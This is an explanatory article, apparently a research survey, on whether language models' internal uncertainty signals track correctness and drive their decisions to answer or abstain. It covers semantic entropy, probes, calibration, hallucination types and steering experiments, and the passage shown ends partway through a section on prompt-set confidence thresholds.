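# Whether language models' internal uncertainty governs what they say, and how fluency interferes

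## What is an internal uncertainty signal?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, predicting at each step what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models. These models answer many questions correctly, but they also produce hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact. Readers can seldom recognize hallucinations by their tone.

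An internal uncertainty signal is any measurable quantity in a model's output probabilities, repeated answers or internal numerical states that varies with how likely its answer is to be wrong. For example, when an answer is wrong, the model's probabilities are often spread over several options instead of concentrated on one, or the answer changes when someone repeats the question. The term does not imply that the model feels unsure. Whether the signal affects what the model writes depends on how the model generates the text.

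### From prompt to probabilities

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Much of the recall of facts seems to happen in the feed-forward networks.

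Both components add their output to the vector that is already there. The vector at a given layer and position is a hidden state, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the workings of neural networks, write it as an equation, which in words comes to this:

hidden state after layer L = starting vector + everything that attention and feed-forward components have added in layers 1 to L

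After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. That gives each token a score, or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into next-token probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. A decoding rule picks one token, either the most likely or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, and the model runs again with that token added to the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it.

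This loop has no separate stage for checking a claim before the model states it. Uncertainty can change the answer only through the same hidden states and scores that produce everything else in the output.

### Why a token's probability is not a claim's probability

If a model is asked what year a certain bridge opened and gives the token "1931" a probability of 0.6, that does not mean the model is 60% sure of the date, for several reasons.

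The probability a model gives an answer is split among the different ways of wording it. "1931", "In 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1931" all give the same answer, but each gets only part of the probability. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) argued that, in multiple-choice questions, the probability of the string for an option is not the probability of choosing the idea it expresses. A model could put nearly all its probability on one date while giving no single sentence that names the date more than a few per cent.

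The preceding text also affects the probabilities. After "The bridge opened in", years will be more probable than other continuations, whether or not the training data ever mentioned this bridge. If the tokenizer splits "1931" into "19" and "31", the first half may get a probability close to 1 merely because so many bridges date from the twentieth century. A high score here partly measures fluency, meaning how well a continuation fits the grammar, the genre and the text so far, whether or not it is true.

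*Express Your Doubts* (2025) starts from the traditional definition of a language model as a probability distribution over strings of text. An ideal model in this sense would match the data it learned from. So if most writers repeat a wrong date for the bridge, a perfect predictor of their writing correctly gives that date a high probability.

Philosophers have looked for ways to turn the probabilities of tokens into probabilities of propositions. *Are language models rational?* (2024) considers the simple method of asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and taking the probability that the next token is "yes". This works for any proposition and mostly avoids splitting the probability between different wordings of the same answer. But the result still depends on the prompt, and adding instructions to tidy up the reply slightly changes that prompt. Token probabilities are evidence about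 how likely a claim is to be right, but we have to check answers to find out how good that evidence is.

### Four ways of reading uncertainty

Methods for measuring uncertainty differ in where they measure it, and therefore in how much access to the model they need. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts about 159 papers on this basis. Black-box methods need only the model's text. Grey-box methods also need its output probabilities, which some companies supply with each reply. White-box methods need the hidden states, which usually means having the model's weights.

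Token probabilities are the oldest source and the cheapest, since one run of the model is enough. The simplest measure is the probability of the likeliest token. Another is entropy, which takes in the whole distribution:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all the options, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and ln n when n options are equally likely. Longer answers need a correction because each added token lowers the answer's total probability. The usual correction is to average the log-probability per token. This tends to help, though Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, concede that it has little theoretical justification.

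Another approach is to ask the same question many times, with random sampling switched on, and check whether the answers agree. Their consistency is the model's intrinsic confidence. A word-for-word comparison would treat paraphrases as different answers, so Farquhar and colleagues compare meanings. They draw ten answers and use a second language model to judge whether two answers entail each other, meaning that if either is true in the context of the question, the other must be too. Answers that entail each other go into one cluster. Semantic entropy is the entropy over the clusters.

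Suppose that ten answers about the bridge split three ways: six say 1931, three say 1932 and one says 1934. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

semantic entropy = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

Ten identical dates would give 0, an even split among three dates about 1.10, and ten different dates 2.30.

Suppose instead that all ten answers say 1931 but no two use the same sentence. Entropy over the exact strings is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the highest value that ten samples can give, while semantic entropy is 0. Differences in wording can also raise the entropy of a single token. If half the answers begin with "It" and half with "The", the entropy of the first token is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, even though every answer gives 1931. If the ten answers in the 6–3–1 split were each worded differently, the string entropy would again be 2.30 nats, with 0.90 due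 to the date and 1.40 to the phrasing. Someone who saw only the string entropy could not tell whether the answers gave different dates or just used different wording.

The calculation above uses the share of answers in each cluster, so it needs only the text. Farquhar and colleagues devised this "discrete" version because GPT-4's output probabilities were not available at the time. Their main version weights each answer by its probability, which requires grey-box access. The two versions perform about equally well.

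Semantic entropy can also mislead. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The clustering treated these as different answers and flagged the model as uncertain, although the two replies agree for most purposes. A more serious failure is the opposite one, in which the model gives the same wrong year ten times and the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They exclude errors that the model learned from its training data and repeats consistently.

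A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's hidden states. A researcher runs the model on several thousand questions, saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and position for each, and labels each case, for instance by whether the model's answer was right or whether the question had an answer. The classifier then learns a weight for each number in the hidden state, so that the weighted sum is high for one label and low for the other. Unlike resampling, a probe needs only one run of the model on a new question, and if it uses the hidden states of the prompt, it makes its prediction before the model writes anything.

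Probes can also be trained without an answer key. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains its probes to predict the semantic entropy that about ten samples would give, so this compute-heavy measurement is needed only while building the probe.

A probe can detect uncertainty that sampling misses. Liang and colleagues give the example of a maths question on which the sampled answers of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, all agree on a wrong result, while the hidden state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This is possible because the model computes its token probabilities from the hidden state, and the spread of meanings follows from those probabilities, so each step can lose information from the hidden state but not add any. But probes depend on their training examples, and a classifier that Farquhar and colleagues trained on hidden states did worse when the new questions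 came from a different dataset. A complicated probe may also compute the property it is meant to detect from unrelated features. Barez and colleagues advise keeping probes simple and comparing them with probes trained on random representations.

Finally, one can ask the model how confident it is. Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states in words ("almost certain") or as a percentage ("90% sure"). A hedge such as "probably" in an ordinary answer also counts. Verbal confidence is easy to collect and needs only black-box access. But the model generates "90%" the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the figure is a report that may not agree with the other readings. Verbal confidence is therefore not an internal uncertainty signal as defined above, though it can be compared with one.

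A model's stated confidence can still be useful. Post-training, which uses examples, human preferences or rewards to turn a text predictor into an assistant, can weaken the match between token probabilities and accuracy. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), asking the model to state its confidence as a number can then work better than reading its raw probabilities, although prompting alone does not reliably fix overconfidence.

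| Reading | What it uses | Access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Next-token probabilities from one run | Grey-box | Mix uncertainty about the fact with choice of words |
| Repeated samples | Several answers, compared by meaning | Black-box; grey-box if weighted by probability | Miss errors that recur in every sample |
| Probe | Hidden states from one run, plus labelled examples for training | White-box | May fail on new kinds of question |
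| Verbal confidence | The model's own statement | Black-box | May not match any of the other readings |

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose one of these methods produces a confidence score between 0 and 1. People want such a score to do two things, and it can do one well while failing completely at the other.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy over many answers. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band.

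Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure it with AUROC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and assigns every answer a confidence of 0.6. Its calibration error is zero, because all the answers fall into one confidence band where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.6. But its confidence doesn't discriminate between right and wrong answers at all. Every comparison between the two is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), which tests models in African languages, illustrates the same problem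 with a model that is right 30% of the time and always reports 30% confidence.

Such a score can't help a model decide when to abstain, which means declining a question because the model doesn't know the answer or information is missing, not because the request is harmful. The model answers every question if the threshold is 0.5 and none if it is 0.7, and no threshold removes the 40 errors while keeping the 60 correct answers.

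A model can also discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers while being badly calibrated. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and gives 0.99 confidence to each right answer and 0.98 to each wrong one. A threshold of 0.985 would remove every error, but the model's average confidence is about 99%, far above its accuracy. A user who doesn't know about the threshold can't tell that an answer marked "98% sure" is wrong.

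Which measure matters depends on the use. For abstention, discrimination matters most, because a designer can set the threshold wherever it works best. For a number that people will read and act on, calibration matters as much as discrimination. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a practical reason to prefer AUROC when comparing methods. Verbal percentages often use a distorted scale, and agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values, but both may still rank answers well. Real signals fall between the extremes, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts most published AUROC values for realistic factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85.

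### What it would take for the signal to govern

Even a signal with excellent discrimination might do nothing. To say that internal uncertainty governs what a model says is to assert three links:

- The signal tracks the truth: it indicates more uncertainty when the answer is wrong than when it is right.
- The decision to answer depends on the signal: if the signal were different and the question the same, the model would sometimes abstain where it now answers, or answer where it now abstains.
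- The wording reports the signal: when the model does answer, a firm statement goes with high intrinsic confidence and a hedged one with low, a match that researchers call faithful uncertainty.

Any of these links can hold while another fails. The model whose ten answers split 6–3–1 over the bridge might tell a user who asks once, "The bridge opened in 1931". Its uncertainty is measurable, but neither its decision to answer nor its wording reflects it. Another model might open every reply with "I may be mistaken, but", so its hedges carry no information. A third might abstain whenever a question contains a rare name. Many of those abstentions would be sensible, so a researcher could easily mistake a reaction to the name for the effect of an uncertainty signal.

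The rare-name case shows why dependence is the hardest link to establish. Suppose a probe on the hidden states predicts with 90% accuracy whether the model will abstain. The model may use the information that the probe reads, or later layers may not use it at all, or the rare name may affect both the probe's reading and the decision by separate routes. The probe's accuracy would be 90% in each case. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, identifies the disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of the method, and Barez and colleagues list the claim that "the model uses" a property among those that probing alone cannot support.

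An intervention changes the hidden state but keeps the question the same. In steering, researchers add a vector to the hidden states while the model is generating. They often compute this vector by averaging the hidden states over questions with some property and subtracting the average over questions without it. Adding a multiple of the vector pushes the model towards the property, and subtracting it pushes the model away. If a push towards uncertainty makes the model abstain on a question it would otherwise have answered, the change to the hidden states caused the abstention.

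Removal works in the opposite direction. If w is the direction that a probe has found, one can subtract from the hidden state h its component along that direction:

new h = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

The probe can then no longer detect the property along w, and the researcher checks whether the model behaves differently. A third technique, activation patching, copies a hidden state from one run into another. Lincroft and colleagues use a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which the model completes with "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". When they copy a single hidden state from the Eiffel Tower run into the same layer of the Colosseum run, the model completes the Colosseum prompt with "Paris".

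These tests sometimes contradict the probes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could accurately read the count from the objects' positions, but patching those positions had no effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching the same positions flipped the answer, although probes could read little about the count there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied language models by splitting their hidden states into many separate features and deleting these in groups. Deleting features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the output far more often than deleting the same number of features that only the probe relied on. A good part of what the probe had learned therefore had little or no effect on the model's behaviour.

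Intervention results can also be misread. Removing a direction may change nothing because the model holds the same information elsewhere in the hidden state, so a null result does not prove that the information goes unused. If removal does change behaviour, it may have damaged a neighbouring property as well. Successful steering shows that a direction can move the decision, but not that the model ordinarily decides by it. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusals may not be the only representation of refusal in the model, or a complete one. Steering experiments therefore need controls. A push of equal size in a random direction should have much less effect, and the text should stay coherent. The most persuasive case for dependence would both add and remove the same signal, with added uncertainty making the model abstain and removed uncertainty making it answer questions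 it had been declining.

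## How well do the signals separate right answers from wrong ones?

Researchers have studied the link between the signal and the truth longer than the other two, and the early results were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities matched their accuracy well. For open questions, the researchers had a model write an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true. The probability it gave to "True", which they called P(True), helped separate right answers from wrong ones, and worked better in larger models.

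Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), short for "I know": the probability of getting a question right, estimated before the model writes any answer. Models trained on trivia could predict to some extent which arithmetic, coding and story-completion problems they would solve, but their probabilities were badly calibrated on these new tasks. To check whether the models had simply learned which questions are hard in general, the researchers compared two models of similar ability but different training data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy and calibration both fell significantly when one option was replaced with "none of the above", the closest option to abstaining.

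Two years later, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that hidden states contain more information about errors than earlier probes had picked up. Most earlier probes read the hidden state at the end of the question or the end of the reply. Orgad and colleagues read it at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, this raised the AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct from 0.71 at the last token of the reply to 0.85. On maths problems it went from 0.74 to 0.92. Sometimes a probe could pick out the right answer even when the model kept writing a wrong one.

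The hidden state at "Hartford" exists only after the model has written "Hartford", so a system could use that reading to withdraw or flag the answer, but not to decide whether to start answering or abstain. That decision has to rely on what is available at the end of the question, where the same kind of probe scored 0.76. The probes also failed to transfer between kinds of task, except where the tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several separate encodings of truth instead of a universal one.

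### What imperfect discrimination costs

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* bases its range of 0.70 to 0.85 for realistic factual questions on results such as semantic entropy's average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 also reached 0.79 at best on medical questions, while GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. Scores like these are good enough for many purposes, but a model that abstains needs a confidence cutoff, and it loses every right answer that falls below it.

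The paper illustrates the downside with a simulation of 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. Right answers tend to get high scores and wrong answers low ones, but the scores overlap enough that the AUROC is 0.71. The simulated scores are almost perfectly calibrated, so any downside comes from the overlap alone.

Out of every 100 questions, the model gets 75 right and 25 wrong. Because of the overlap, a threshold high enough to cut the wrong answers to 5 also removes about 39 of the right ones, or 52%. The model then answers 41 questions and gets 36 right. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss would be about 28% of the right answers. The loss drops below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95, well above anything the paper found for questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

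The 5% target in this simulation is more lenient than it looks, because it is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Of the 41 answers the model still gives, 5 are wrong, which is 12%. With the same simulated scores, getting errors down to 5% of the answers given would mean losing about 97% of the right ones. The loss also depends on how often the model is wrong to begin with. If it started with 10% errors instead of 25%, the same signal could reduce errors to 5% of all questions with a loss of about a fifth of the right answers.

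Two signals with the same AUROC can also lose different numbers of right answers when removing the same number of errors, because AUROC averages over all thresholds. If a few errors have the highest scores, even a strict threshold will keep them while dropping many right answers. The paper therefore recommends plotting the whole curve of right answers lost against errors removed. Its broader claim, that models may lack the information needed to separate truths from errors perfectly, is a conjecture. It proposes keeping the doubtful answers but hedging them. The main opposing view is that the information is there and researchers need better probes to extract it.

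### Errors that look like recall

Some of the overlap may come from the way models retrieve facts. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", because its training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together. He was born in Honolulu, but the wrong answer draws on a real association with him, just as a right answer would. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, set out to compare such errors with those that have little to do with the person in the question.

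The researchers asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth in 12,293 prompts. When a model answered wrongly, they blocked its attention heads from reading the person's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called the error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

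Inside the models, associated hallucinations closely resembled right answers. The vectors for the person's name were about the same size, and the hidden states at the last token overlapped. Unassociated hallucinations formed a separate cluster. A probe on the last token separated them from right answers with an AUROC of 0.93 in LLaMA and 0.92 in Mistral, but for associated hallucinations the AUROC was only 0.69 and 0.63. The probability of the answer token was no better than chance for associated hallucinations, at 0.49 and 0.46, and agreement among five sampled answers reached only about 0.62. According to Cheang and colleagues, these detectors mostly detect whether the model is drawing on stored knowledge, which it can also do when its answer is false.

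Errors about famous subjects are more often hard to detect, because a larger share of them are associated hallucinations. For people whose Wikipedia pages get the fewest views, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For the most popular group, the shares were 34% and 14%, so almost three in ten errors were associated hallucinations.

The difference also showed up when Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse. After training on unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, but only 28% of those that had led to associated hallucinations. It also refused 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated hallucinations, it refused only 33% of new questions that had led to associated hallucinations.

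Some of the resemblance follows from the method. Cheang and colleagues required associated hallucinations to depend on the person's name at least as much as the average right answer does, so similar attention patterns are unsurprising. They acknowledge this, but point out that separate interventions on the name's hidden states and on the last token led to the same conclusion. They also probed the last token at the final layer, whereas Orgad and colleagues usually got their best results at the answer itself, in middle to later layers, so a probe there might do better. The score of 0.69 is weak but above chance, so the hidden states carry at least a little information about truth beyond whether the model is recalling something.

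### Wrong answers given with high certainty

A model can also be certain of a wrong answer to a question it usually gets right. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. They selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked the same questions with a different introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and collected the answers that became wrong.

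The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain.

These errors don't look random. When Simhi and colleagues compared two introductions, the certain errors of Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by first-token probability, overlapped by 27%, against less than 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. Instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised the probabilities of wrong answers. About 20% of the original Mistral model's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more.

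Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, extended this work into a classification of errors by knowledge and certainty:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model reliably answers correctly when asked directly | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model never answers correctly | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Despite its name, "informed hedging" requires no hedge in the text, only low certainty in the model's probabilities or samples.

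Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when prompted for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses. Wording changes like this caused errors on about 4% to 14% of the questions that a model reliably got right. On average, 9% to 43% of these errors were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure.

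To check the knowledge half of the classification, the researchers steered the models' hidden states towards those that accompany right answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of errors on TriviaQA questions that the model could answer, but only 5% to 7% on questions it had never answered correctly. The difference suggests that the two groups are distinct, although steering left most errors in both uncorrected.

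High-certainty errors on known facts are a small part of the problem. Multiplying the rates in *HACK* gives a rate of at most about 2 in 100 questions. By comparison, the models never gave the right answer to about 30 in 100 questions on TriviaQA and more than 60 in 100 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The researchers also provoked the high-certainty errors deliberately, and they note that errors in ordinary use may have other causes. But a threshold based on certainty will miss high-certainty errors however well it works on average.

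In *HACK*, abstention methods based on certainty worked well on errors overall but much less well on high-certainty errors, while a probe on the hidden states did almost as well on high-certainty errors as on other errors. This seems to conflict with the weak results of Cheang and colleagues on associated hallucinations. One possible explanation is that the model in *HACK* had the right answer available, which may leave a trace in the hidden states, whereas a model that confuses a person's father with another relative may never have learned the father's name. Neither experiment tests this directly.

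### A wrong answer or an unanswerable question?

The questions so far have all had right answers, but a model should also abstain when a question has no answer or rests on a false assumption, as in "When did Marie Curie win the Fields Medal?" In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) found that different signals track whether a model is unsure of an answer and whether it recognizes that a question has none.

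Wagner tested five instruction-tuned models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. For each model, he trained simple classifiers on confidence measures from the output and on the hidden state at the end of the question. He then used the same method to test for false assumptions on CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The table gives the range of AUROC values across the five models, along with results for a classifier that uses only the words of the question.

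| What the classifier has to separate | Output confidence | Hidden state | Question's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers (SelfAware) | 0.64–0.84 | 0.59–0.88 | not reported |
| Answerable and unanswerable questions (SelfAware) | 0.54–0.67 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.87 |
| Sound and false assumptions (CREPE) | 0.50–0.58 | 0.69–0.73 | 0.59 |

Output confidence was generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions got similar scores. A threshold on output confidence therefore does little to stop a model from answering a question that has no answer. The hidden-state classifier for answerability instead grouped the questions the model got wrong with those it got right, and separated both from the unanswerable ones. This grouping remained when Wagner left all the wrongly answered questions out of the training data, so the labels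 alone don't explain it.

The scores of 0.97 to 0.99 are less impressive than they look, because SelfAware's unanswerable questions come from different sources than its answerable ones and use different vocabulary, so a classifier can reach 0.87 from the words alone. On CREPE, where both kinds of question come from the same forum, the hidden-state score falls to around 0.7. That is still better than output confidence, which is close to chance because the models answer questions with false assumptions as confidently as sound ones. Asking a model directly whether a question's assumptions are sound gave 0.67 at best, and 0.43, worse than chance, for one model.

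### How much depends on the probe, the data and the model?

The placement of the probe makes a large difference. Moving it from the end of the reply to the answer itself raised its score for one model on TriviaQA from 0.71 to 0.85, a span that covers nearly the whole range of published results for factual questions. In the simulation, the same improvement would cut the loss of right answers from 52% to about 28%. A low score may therefore mean that the probe was in the wrong place, not that the hidden states lack the information. But 0.85 is still far below 0.95, and the probe reached 0.85 only after the model had written its answer.

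The data may matter even more. The same type of probe on the same model scored 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.69 on associated ones, so its overall score depends largely on how many of each a test contains. A benchmark full of obscure people will make hidden states look like a good guide to the truth, while one about celebrities may make them look like a poor one. Training on both kinds of error doesn't solve the problem, because detection of unassociated hallucinations fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8 when Cheang and colleagues added associated ones to the training set. A mixed score is more realistic, since in practice nobody can sort the errors in advance.

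The evidence on model size is mixed. In Wagner's experiments, hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.6 in models with 2 and 3 billion parameters and 0.80 to 0.88 in those with 7 to 14 billion, though these figures are uncertain because each model got only a few dozen questions right. Simhi and colleagues, by contrast, found that Gemma-2-27B was at least as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version. Apart from Anthropic's work, the probe experiments described here used models with at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Wagner draws no conclusion about models with 70 billion or more.

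Larger models usually know more facts, so there could be fewer errors to catch even if the signal gets no better. But the remaining errors may be harder to catch. If a model learns enough about obscure people to stop guessing at random, a larger share of its remaining mistakes could be associated hallucinations, which the probes detected least well.

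## Do models use their confidence to decide whether to answer?

Researchers can apply a confidence threshold to a model's answers from outside, but two papers reach seemingly incompatible conclusions about whether models follow one on their own. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that confidence drives the choice between answering and abstaining. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that models hardly ever abstain, however heavily the prompt penalizes errors.

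### Confidence before and after a fifth option

Kumaran and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Princeton University, used SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and gave each question one right option and three wrong ones. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate".

In the first of four phases, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B each answered 1,000 questions. The researchers took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. The models had no option to abstain in this phase, so a decision to abstain could not have affected the measurement. The raw probabilities were far too high, so the researchers divided the models' scores by a constant before applying softmax. They chose the constant that best matched confidence to accuracy on a separate set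 of 1,000 questions. For GPT-4o it was 4.1, so if only two options are in contention and their scores differ by 8.2, the correction lowers the probability of the higher-scoring option from 99.97% to 88%.

The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option that let the models abstain. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, and the line "It's better to be safe than sorry." GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong. When it had to answer every question, it got 63.7% right and 36.3% wrong. With the option to abstain, it therefore gave about 23 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 34 fewer right ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

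To find out what the abstentions depended on, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

probability of abstaining = σ(b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Confidence here is the figure from the first phase. The researchers measured a question's difficulty by how often GPT-4o answered it correctly over 20 runs with the options rearranged. They also tried predicting abstention from how closely Wikipedia extracts matched the question, and from ten numbers that summarize the question's topic and wording. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these. A 10-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

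The fit also gives an implicit threshold, the confidence at which the model is as likely to answer as to abstain. The paper puts GPT-4o's threshold at about 77%, but this number is rough. The version of the fit that uses confidence alone (b₀ = 2.746, b₁ = −4.871) gives a threshold of 2.746/4.871, or 56%.

| Model | Right answers when it had to answer | Abstentions when it had the option | Implicit threshold |
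|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38% |

Confidence predicted abstention in all four models, but the level of confidence required for an answer varied widely between them. Gemma was the least accurate and the least inclined to abstain.

The researchers ruled out only fairly crude alternative explanations. The ten numbers they used to represent each question keep only 23% of the variation in the longer numerical summaries, so the researchers might have missed, for instance, a habit of abstaining on unfamiliar names. Confidence alone also predicted GPT-4o's abstentions only loosely, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 0 is no better than knowing the overall abstention rate and 1 is perfect prediction.

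### Pushing the model towards an answer

The third phase tested causation by steering Gemma, the one model whose hidden states the researchers manipulated. For each question that Gemma had answered correctly in the second phase, they computed a margin:

margin = probability of the best answer − probability of the abstain option

They picked 25 questions with large margins and 25 with small ones, and averaged each group's hidden states at the last token of the prompt. The difference between the two averages was the "high-confidence" vector, and its reverse was the "low-confidence" vector. They then added multiples of these vectors to Gemma's hidden states on 500 new questions.

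Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions. The strongest low-confidence push raised that to 66.5%, and the strongest high-confidence push lowered it to 7.0%. The accuracy of its answers changed little, falling from 59.2% under the low-confidence push to 53.7% under the high-confidence one. Per 100 questions, Gemma gave about 20 right answers and 14 wrong ones under the low-confidence push, and about 50 right and 43 wrong under the high-confidence one. It was almost as accurate on the extra questions it answered under the high-confidence push as on those it answered even under the low-confidence one.

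A further analysis split the effect into parts. The shift in probability from the abstain option to the best answer, which the researchers call confidence redistribution, accounted for 67.1% of the total effect, or 71.0% when they controlled for question difficulty. A change in policy, meaning that the model became more or less likely to abstain at the same level of confidence in its best answer, accounted for 26.2%.

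These results show that the hidden states at that position can control the choice, but they are weaker evidence that an estimate of being right controls it. The two groups of questions used to build the vector differed in Gemma's average confidence in its best answer (0.64 against 0.29), but also in its probability of abstaining (0.12 against 0.27). The vector may therefore represent confidence in the answer, an inclination to pick option 5, or a mixture of the two. Kumaran and colleagues built it this way because they wanted to change the representation that is active while the model decides. They used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly and balanced the numbers of the chosen options, so the vector should not simply encode correctness or a preference for option 2, but these precautions do not separate confidence from the inclination to abstain.

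The 67.1% figure doesn't distinguish between them either. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when option 5 was more probable than every answer. Redistribution measures the change in the gap between option 5 and the answers. Any steering that flips the choice has to change that gap, even if it acts directly on option 5 and doesn't change the model's assessment of the answers. The paper compares steered runs with unsteered ones and describes no control with a random direction.

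A more telling experiment would build the vector from the first phase, when option 5 didn't exist, and apply it in the second. The researchers did not report that test, but they trained probes on Gemma's hidden states from the first phase, just before the model gave its answer. The probes explained 58% of the variation in its corrected confidence and 39% of the variation in the confidence it stated in words. The same hidden states predicted which questions Gemma would later decline, even after the researchers accounted for both kinds of confidence (AUROC 0.77). A good part of the later decision was therefore predictable before the model was given the option to abstain, which supports the idea that abstention draws on something more basic than a response to option 5. The researchers don't know what the hidden states contain beyond the two kinds of confidence that would predict abstention,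 but it doesn't seem to be information about whether the answer is correct. Their probe for correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.59, and whatever it detected beyond the two kinds of confidence did not help predict abstention.

### A threshold in the prompt

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models when to abstain. It told them to estimate privately how likely their answer was to be right, answer if the estimate was above a given threshold, and otherwise choose option 5, which now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. The threshold ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

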